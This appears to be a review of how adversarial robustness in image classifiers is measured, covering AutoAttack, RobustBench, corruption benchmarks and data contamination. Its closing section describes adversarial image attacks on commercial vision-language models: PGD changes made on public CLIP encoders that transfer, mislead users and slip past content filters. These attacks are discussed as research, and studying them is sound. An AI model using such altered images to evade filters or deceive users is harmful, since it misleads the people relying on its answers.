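Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving, it goes back to the best image found so far. With a budget of 8/255,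 for example, the steps start at 16/255, and if only 14 of the first 22 raise the loss, they drop to 8/255. The attack searches widely at first and more finely later. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

The trouble with cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the logits. Take the logits from the first section, 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. If the network's designer multiplies all its logits by 100, they become 400, 200 and 0. Every answer stays the same, but the confidence in "cat" is now so close to 100% that ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

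$$\text{DLR loss}=\frac{w-c}{t_1-t_3}$$

Here *c* is the logit of the correct class, *w* is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. For the cat picture the loss is (2 − 4)/(4 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. If the attack raises the dog logit from 2 to 3, the loss rises to −0.25. If the dog logit reaches 5, the loss is (5 − 4)/(5 − 0) = 0.2, and a positive loss means the network's answer is wrong.

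The choice of loss can determine whether an attack succeeds. One published network had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 0% with a targeted version of the DLR loss.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine likeliest wrong classes (on CIFAR-10, all of them).
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, aimed at the same nine classes.
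4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. One success shows that a harmful change exists, and different attacks succeed on different images. On one network, accuracy was 33.61% under the second attack alone, 31.19% under the third alone, and 29.35% under all four combined.

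Using different attacks also protects against one of them failing completely. The DLR attack was less than 12 points behind the best single attack on every network, but each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on at least one network.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, without adapting it to each defence, on 49 networks from recent papers, all of which gave the same output each time for the same input. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference was over 10 points for 13 networks and over 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the one from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation.

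AutoAttack could still fall well short of a good adaptive attack. For *k*-winners-take-all, the defence whose abrupt jumps mislead gradient attacks, AutoAttack cut robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut accuracy further, to 7.40%.

### What the leaderboard accepts

RobustBench is a public leaderboard, begun in 2020, that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers, Croce and colleagues, run the test themselves on the networks that designers submit. They exclude three kinds of defence because these tend to stop standard attacks without making the network much more robust.

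RobustBench requires networks to have gradients that are generally not zero, which excludes a defence that rounds its inputs. BPDA can attack such a defence by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation, but someone has to choose the approximation for each defence. RobustBench also bans randomised networks. They may classify the same input correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which changes the meaning of robust accuracy, and their noisy gradients weaken the attacks. Networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image are also excluded, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or computationally demanding.

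Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and that randomness can improve robustness and even help to provide certificates. They chose reliable scores over accepting every defence, and say that they will relax the rules if someone finds a standard test for the excluded defences. The leaderboard can't show whether adversarial training is better than every other approach, because many of the alternatives are not eligible.

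Designers must also publish a paper and share the network's weights with the organisers, though not necessarily with the public. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

Square Attack lowered the accuracy of the *k*-winners-take-all network by more than 10 points after the three gradient attacks had finished, which is a classic sign of misleading gradients. In response, AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, and ranks networks by that figure.

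### From 44% to 74%

The main leaderboard is for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An ordinary network listed there classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none under AutoAttack. The table shows some entries that marked progress.

| Year | Main change | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
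| 2020 | A larger network, with extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation, with extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A redesigned network, also with 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | A larger network, with 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

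The entry with 66.11% never held first place, because a network trained on extra real photographs already had 66.58%. The 66.11% entry was the best of those that used no extra photographs, and the later leaders also used synthetic images. All of these networks were still trained with forms of adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose by 15 points between 2017 and 2019, and took five more years to rise by another 14. Extra data probably explains less than half of the early rise, because a 2019 network trained with TRADES and no extra photographs reached 53.08%.

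The network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) was still first on the leaderboard in spring 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher AutoAttack score of 74.97% with a vision transformer, which reached 95.76% on unaltered images, but that network isn't on the leaderboard. The newest entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard has become a less reliable guide to the state of the art.

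Robust networks are still somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 networks scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower on these images than ordinary networks of the same design.

### A ceiling near 90%

Would more computing power finish the job? Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of varying quality. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their formula is

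$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, and *E* remains. Translated into accuracy, that remaining loss puts the ceiling at about 90%.

The formula was useful at practical sizes, where it indicated that the network that scored 70.69% had been too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with less than a third as many weights on more images, and it scored 71.59%.

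It forecasts that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. That is several hundred million times the computation used to train the leading network, so the forecast extrapolates the formula far beyond the data, and a better training method could change it.

Three of the researchers and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then labelled the 2,629 altered test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's best network. The three people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on these images than on the originals. If they had labelled all the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

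Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

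The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on three people from the research team and on images designed to fool a network rather than people. The invalid images matter more. Researchers chose the budget of 8/255 assuming that no change within it would alter the correct label, which appears to be false for about 7% of the test set. On these images, the leaderboard counts a network's answer as wrong even when it matches the answer people give.

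The invalid images account for only part of the shortfall. Without them, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score rises to 96.46%. Most of the network's 2,629 failures were on images that people could still recognize.

### Additions that fooled AutoAttack

Designers can end up building for a fixed test, even without meaning to. The clearest evidence comes from networks on the leaderboard that add something to an earlier entry.

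*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a step to each layer of a trained network. If a value inside the network is close to its average over the training set, the step replaces it with that average. With an average of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.2, a value of 0.9 becomes 1.0, while 1.3 stays as it is. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them. With this step added, the leading network reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a new record.

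Within the threshold, though, the step's output is flat and its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues knew this, which is why they added the step after training instead of before. They chose the threshold that gave the highest measured robustness without hurting ordinary accuracy. But measured robustness can rise whether a threshold removes weaknesses or merely hides them from the attack. When testers used BPDA to get a gradient past the step, accuracy fell to 73.10%. The table shows the three additions for which a further attack made a large difference.

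| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, AutoAttack showed a gain where the better attack showed a loss. For the neural ODE block, a component that processes its input by solving a differential equation, the better attack only added images made to fool the original network. AutoAttack's automatic warning marked that entry as potentially unreliable but missed both MeanSparse entries.

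The organisers reply that RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and invites anyone to submit a better attack. The correction of MeanSparse shows that this can work. Across the leaderboard, further attacks have lowered AutoAttack's figure by more than one point for only four of 98 defences. This is reassuring for plain adversarial training, but less so for unusual designs, because nobody knows how many of the other entries have faced a serious adaptive attack.

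AutoAttack is slow, so researchers often run only part of it, or a faster attack, and report the result as robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to results from 40 steps of PGD, which typically gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack does. That difference hardly matters for a trend over many networks, but it would matter for a ranking, where the entries with 70.69% and 71.07% are only 0.38 points apart. Testing on fewer images also adds uncertainty. With 1,000 images and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

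### Attacks the networks weren't trained for

Most networks on the leaderboard were trained against the same kind of change AutoAttack makes. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested how such networks cope with other changes, using 16 defences and nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types included changes limited by the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, shifts in colour, small movements of pixels and elastic distortions. To save time, Dai and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four parts for the norm-limited attacks.

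Some attacks are harder than others, so they compared each defence with a specialist, a small network trained against the very attack in question:

$$\mathrm{score}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the defence under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under the attack}}$$

A defence scores 50 if it keeps 30% accuracy where the specialist keeps 60%. Averaged over all 180 attacks, the best defence scored 67.76. On its worst attack, every defence did worse than random guessing, and the best scored 3.30. Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to defend against, and no defence averaged more than 38.48 against elastic distortions.

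The worst-case figure is a very strict standard. It is the lowest of 180 results, and each specialist had to resist only one attack, so perhaps no single network could match them all. Even so, a score near 3 means that a defence had almost no protection against an attack that a small network could learn to resist.

A more troubling result for the leaderboard is that the methods behind its progress didn't carry over well. In further experiments by Dai and colleagues, smaller networks generally scored higher than larger ones, and a million extra synthetic images raised the average score but made little difference to the worst case. Talluri also found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms across ten robust networks.

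Croce and colleagues anticipated this objection. They describe resistance to small norm-limited changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't make a network safe to deploy. This is a fair defence of the benchmark, but it also means that 73.71% isn't a general measure of robustness.

### Testing the attacks and drawing the whole curve

Comparing networks at a single budget can be misleading, even within one norm. One network may keep 70% accuracy at 8/255 but collapse at slightly larger budgets, while another has lower accuracy at 8/255 but declines slowly. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how robust accuracy falls as the budget grows for 20 CIFAR-10 networks and ten ImageNet networks. As they varied the budget, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet networks moved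 by at least two in the L-infinity ranking. Under L-infinity, though, they found only one pair of networks, on ImageNet, whose order reversed above the leaderboard's budget. The choice of budget therefore seems less of a problem for the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard than for the others.

These curves come from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest harmful change to each image instead of any harmful change within a fixed budget. If the smallest change found for an image is 0.02, the image counts as robust at every budget below 0.02 and broken at 0.02 and above. One run gives an estimate for every budget.

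AttackBench (2025) had already compared such attacks with one another. It runs many attacks with the same number of queries and records the smallest change that fools the model on each image. If one attack needs a change of 0.05 and another needs 0.03, it records 0.03. It then scores each attack from 0 to 1 by how close its results come to these combined best results. This lets testers estimate how much more a stronger search might find, which AutoAttack does not. But AttackBench scores each attack separately, so its scores don't reflect that two mediocre attacks that succeed on different images may be better together than one good attack.

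Scionis and colleagues therefore built ensembles of attacks. Their program started with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the result most per query. They built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack did on all 13 networks under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries for a single budget.

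Under L-infinity, the leaderboard's main norm, the largest ensemble barely improved on AutoAttack. On AttackBench's scale, it averaged about 0.996 across the 13 networks, compared with about 0.992 for AutoAttack. This suggests that AutoAttack's scores for conventional robust networks are close to what current gradient attacks can achieve. The frontier is of little use for detecting gradient masking, because every attack in the pool uses gradients, and a defence that weakened all of them would have a frontier that was too high.

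Scionis and colleagues also propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve, so that nobody has to pick a budget. The area extends to the budget at which every network has failed on every image. Some altered images no longer look like their original class at 8/255, and larger budgets will produce more of them. A network can therefore gain area by giving an image its original label when people no longer would.

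## Corrupted and naturally difficult photographs

Fog, a shaking camera or an unusual viewpoint can make a classifier fail even when no one is attacking it. To test for these failures, researchers either damage ordinary photographs in fixed ways or collect real photographs that networks get wrong. Most of these tests measure average performance under difficult conditions, whereas the RobustBench leaderboard measures performance under the worst change an attack can find.

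### Seventy-five ways to damage a photograph

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a dataset made by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs. There are three kinds of noise, four of blur (poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom), and four effects of weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The other four are changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because they want to measure how a network performs on kinds of damage it wasn't trained on.

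Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

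Suppose AlexNet's five error rates add up to 250 points for brightness and 400 for fog. Network A's add up to 125 and 360, and network B's to 175 and 310. Both networks total 485, so a plain average would rank them equal. Dividing by AlexNet's totals gives A corruption errors of 50% and 90%, which average 70%, and B 70% and 77.5%, which average about 74%. A ranks higher because it halved AlexNet's errors on the easier corruption. The division keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also makes the ranking depend partly on which corruptions AlexNet happened to handle well.

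ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7, with corruption errors ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur. Its error rate on clean photographs was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. It therefore made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only about 23% fewer on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Robustness by that measure had hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets.

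### Photographs that fooled ResNet-50

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by downloading labelled pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites and running them through two ResNet-50 classifiers. They discarded a picture if the classifiers got any of ten crops of it right, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same mix-up could appear and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after the filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated mix-ups and 80 after the selection by hand.

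A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, and a DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% correctly. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes, and the researchers estimated their own accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Many mistakes seemed to come from the background. For example, classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

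Few remedies raised accuracy on ImageNet-A much. Adversarial training reached 1.68%, and a ResNet-50 trained on 80% of ImageNet-A still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%. Pre-training on about ten times as much data raised accuracy to 11.41%, and the best of the newer designs, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%.

The filter makes the set unfair to the network used to create it. Suppose two equally good networks each get 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and 60 of those mistakes are the same. A test made from one network's mistakes gives that network 0% and the other 40%. Other networks' low scores on ImageNet-A show that they shared most of ResNet-50's mistakes, but the bias is still visible. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted many networks' scores on ImageNet-A against their ordinary accuracy and found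 a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. A low starting score on a filtered set is therefore poor evidence that the set will stay difficult.

### Do gains on artificial damage carry over?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to find out whether resistance to artificial changes in images also helps with natural distribution shifts, which are differences between unmodified photographs from different sources. One such shift is between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a new test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

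More accurate networks usually do better on any new set, so Taori and colleagues first removed that effect. They fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the standard one. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

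Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on new photographs, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary networks with the same standard accuracies would get 69% and 81% on the new photographs, the first network has an effective robustness of +6 points and the second has −5. A network with high effective robustness can still be a poor choice, because the method used to train it might lower accuracy on both the standard and new sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new set that a method produces in a given network.

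Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and gains on artificially altered images added very little to that prediction. Across the networks with special training or extra data, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24 for effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 for effective robustness to PGD attacks. More training data was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, extra data cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another network trained on 300 times the usual amount of data gained nothing.

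Adversarial training did help with two natural shifts. One test scored networks on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. On one video collection, adversarially trained networks beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points, though the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points. So the low correlations on ImageNetV2 don't rule out a benefit on other shifts.

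### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Most current systems start from an encoder, a large network that turns an image into a list of features. *DINOv3* (2025) compares encoders by training a single layer on top of each to recognise ImageNet's classes. The table also includes the original ResNet-50 results for comparison.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
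| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 2.2% | 76.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.7% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 84.6% | 30.0 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 89.0% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 86.9% | 19.6 |

Unlike ResNet-50, DINOv3 improved on AlexNet more for damaged photographs than for clean ones. Its error rate is 27% of AlexNet's on clean photographs and about 20% of AlexNet's on damaged ones.

The largest Perception Encoder does even better when it matches images to written class names with no ImageNet training. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 85.4% on ordinary ImageNet. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, chosen to be hard to confuse, while ImageNet has 1,000, so the higher score doesn't mean that the ImageNet-A photographs are now easier. Since 92.6% is above the 90% estimated for people, ImageNet-A is close to saturated for the largest encoders. It still separates smaller ones,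 which scored between 80% and 90% in *IronViT* (2026). Researchers still use it routinely. *TuringViT* (2026), for example, averages scores on ImageNet, ImageNet-A and four related sets for its main measure of robustness.

Results on ImageNet-C are less clear. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that scores had levelled off on a simplified version with 16 broad classes. Yet in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur still cut CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object, so some of the remaining errors may be impossible to remove.

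ImageNet-C also inherits ImageNet's wrong labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators rechecked about 3,000 difficult ImageNet photographs using anonymous suggestions that included GPT-4o's answer. They accepted that answer, alone or alongside another label, for about half of the photographs. Near the top of the scale, a difference of one or two points between models may therefore be due more to label errors than to how well the models classify images.

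Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C. It uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers, or breaking it into bent vertical lines. The best network got 67.5% right across 16 classes, GPT-4o got 54.1% and ResNet-50 got 19.9%. In a laboratory test, the average person got 47.0% and the best got 55.2%, though people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. At the highest severity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some networks outscored people by using the background.

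Training one network on LAION-C's six distortions raised its average score from 57% to 88%. This shows that the test is solvable, but also that it would quickly lose its value if developers trained on it.

*AdaLoop* (2026) tested newer chatbots on a standard set and an altered set of visual puzzles, such as jigsaws and paper folding. Scores on the altered set fell from 92.6% to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, from 87.6% to 73.0% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 71.3% to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The models had no special training on either set, so the altered puzzles may simply be harder.

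### Have the networks seen the test?

ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, as did the training data of most large encoders. Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are also common online. A high score could therefore mean that a network can classify unfamiliar kinds of pictures, or that its training data included the same or similar ones.

Duplicates in the training data explain only part of CLIP's success. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those with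 nothing similar in the training data.

The researchers then removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than any image in ImageNet's training set was, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so the removed images had helped CLIP without being essential to its high accuracy.

CLIP's performance on renditions does seem to depend on having seen their style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 7.9% of a deduplicated version of LAION, about 16 million images, were drawings, paintings or other renditions. Most of these remained after the earlier removal of close matches. When the researchers trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs and no renditions, it did noticeably worse on renditions. They call the apparent robustness of web-trained models an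 illusion.

That seems too strong as a general verdict, because the experiment concerns only renditions, and the best networks did well on LAION-C's distortions, which they had probably never seen. The experiment does undermine comparisons that use effective robustness. Taori and colleagues fitted their curve to networks trained on ImageNet, to which sketches were unfamiliar. A CLIP model trained on millions of drawings can beat that curve without being better at handling new styles. The choice of web data also matters. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compares CLIP models trained on six sources and finds that no source gives the most robust model on every test set.

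Developers can check training images for overlap with tests, but the overlap may remain. *FineVision* (2025), an open training set for vision-language models, compared its images with those of 66 public tests. It measured the effect of removing close matches, then released the data with them included, because similarity alone doesn't prove that an image came from a test.

### Random damage or a worst-case search

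Researchers disagree about whether random corruptions or worst-case searches better predict failures in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich point to speech recognition, where researchers concentrate on street noise and background chatter because these are always present, while adversarial sound is much rarer. The same reasoning supports testing vision systems with blur and snow.

ImageNet-C gives equal weight to all 15 kinds of damage and all five severities, so fog counts as much for a camera in a desert as for one on a foggy coast. Its scores therefore don't estimate how often a particular camera will fail, which would require knowing how often each kind of damage occurs where the camera is used.

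Supporters of worst-case testing reply that random trials miss serious weaknesses. Si and Zhang (2026) illustrate this outside image recognition in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, which studies software that writes a program from a few examples of what it should do. One carefully chosen edit to the examples changed the program's behaviour in all eight of their initial tasks, while three kinds of random edit succeeded only 10 to 17% of the time. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) extends the criticism to robust accuracy, which is still an average over images, so a score of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

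A search can show that a failure is possible, but not that it is likely. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes worst-case training as too conservative and proposes probabilistic robustness, which requires the right answer for most changes within the budget instead of all of them. The three-pixel classifier from the first section gave the wrong answer for one of eight combinations of shifts, or 12.5%, so it would pass if the failure limit were 20% and fail if it were 10%. Someone still has to choose the limit, and a rare failure that an attacker can produce at will may matter more than a common one.

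The comparison by Taori and colleagues gives little support to either attacks or artificial corruptions as a general predictor of robustness to natural changes in images, and both predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 poorly. Among the artificial tests, resistance to attacks best predicted consistency across video frames, while resistance to some corruptions, such as blur and brightness, was a better predictor for new collections of photographs. But training on blur or brightness didn't make networks substantially more robust to those collections.

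Labelled photographs from the place where the system will work are probably the most informative test for accidental failures. Random corruption cannot replace an attack when testing for failures that someone causes deliberately. All of this evidence comes from test sets rather than real use, and none of these studies compares its scores with recorded failures in deployed systems.

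## Altered images against commercial vision-language models

Critics have long argued that real attackers have little use for adversarial examples because simpler methods do the same job. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by examining what different attackers need. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector has to keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A spammer can send any message that still carries the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. None of these attackers needs an image that looks identical to an original. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service where an attacker would need one, and found no compelling case.

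Papers on defences often mentioned self-driving cars, which might misread a stop sign that someone had subtly altered. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and car makers have to prepare for missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues also doubted that norms, the mathematical measures of how much an image has changed, match what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most pictures it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

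Catherine Olsson raised similar doubts in 2019, as did Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr in 2021, both of whom had broken many published defences.

### When the user and the model see different pictures

Tramèr later co-wrote a reply to this objection, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), which argues that vision-language models have changed the situation. These models take a picture and a question and answer in words, and many people treat the answers as expert opinion. Users of X ask its chatbot Grok whether a photograph is genuine, and shoppers ask ChatGPT which of two products to buy. They assume that the model recognises the same things in the picture as they do. If a subtle change makes it recognise something else, they get a confident answer about that instead, with no sign that anything is wrong. The change has to be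 subtle because users would notice an obvious one, like the bag over the stop sign.

The threat model has three parties. The model receives a picture and a question. The adversary controls the picture, and in some settings the question too, but does not know the model's weights or hidden instructions. The observer is whoever looks at the conversation, usually the user. An attack succeeds only if the model's answer serves the adversary and the observer notices nothing wrong with the picture.

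Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker with complete control over what the model sees, to find the limit of what such attacks could achieve. This "perception oracle" can show one picture to the observer and an unrelated one to the model, which then answers honestly and within its rules. The oracle can easily get the model to identify person A as person B by showing it a photograph of B. But it can't obtain an answer that no picture would justify. For example, if a user asks a chatbot with access to the news who died today, no picture would make it honest to name a living person.

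An oracle that also chooses the question can get around this. Suppose the observer sees a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, the model receives a photograph of Elon Musk, and the question is "who is it?" The model correctly answers "Elon Musk", and the observer takes this as news of his death. Any real attack that changes pixels can achieve at most what the oracle can.

This reply is closer to Gilmer and colleagues' position than it may seem. A shopper has no original to compare with the altered product photograph, so the photograph only has to look ordinary. Gilmer and colleagues called this a non-suspicious input and already thought it worth studying. Here too, attackers may have simpler options than altering an image. *VisualMontage*, a paper from November 2026, examines how sequences of authentic photographs can mislead models that people ask to check a claim. It covers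 12 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Why changes made on public encoders carry over

The weights of most commercial models are secret, so Zhang and colleagues computed their changes on several public versions of CLIP. CLIP's image encoder turns pictures with similar content into vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues used PGD to adjust the pixels, within a set limit, until the altered picture's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as that of a target picture or phrase. Researchers had proposed this approach in 2016.

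Similarities between image encoders may help explain why attacks transfer to closed models. Many vision-language models feed the output of CLIP or a similar encoder to a language model. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that these models may inherit the encoder's weaknesses. Encoders that differ in design can also represent pictures in similar ways. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared public CLIP encoders with two open vision-language models on 1,000 captioned photographs. The late layers of the encoders grouped the photographs in similar ways, and the match was often closer just before the final layer than at it. A change that works on several encoders at once probably relies on something they share.

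Zhang and colleagues started from a random picture and adjusted it to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with legible fragments of the words. The attack had apparently drawn the content of the phrase into the picture instead of exploiting a quirk of one network. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that PGD relies mostly on shared features once the budget is large enough.

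This explanation remains an inference for closed models, because outsiders don't know which encoders those models use. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer to commercial models is less effective than to open ones, and attributes this to a larger gap between the public encoders and the commercial models.

### Seven case studies

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus, mostly with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on the alterations. Three of their seven case studies concern content filters, which let through 70 to 100% of the altered pictures, in the upper part of the 22 to 100% range reported for the paper's larger tests. The other four concern false claims about events, dangerous advice, mistaken identity and shopping.

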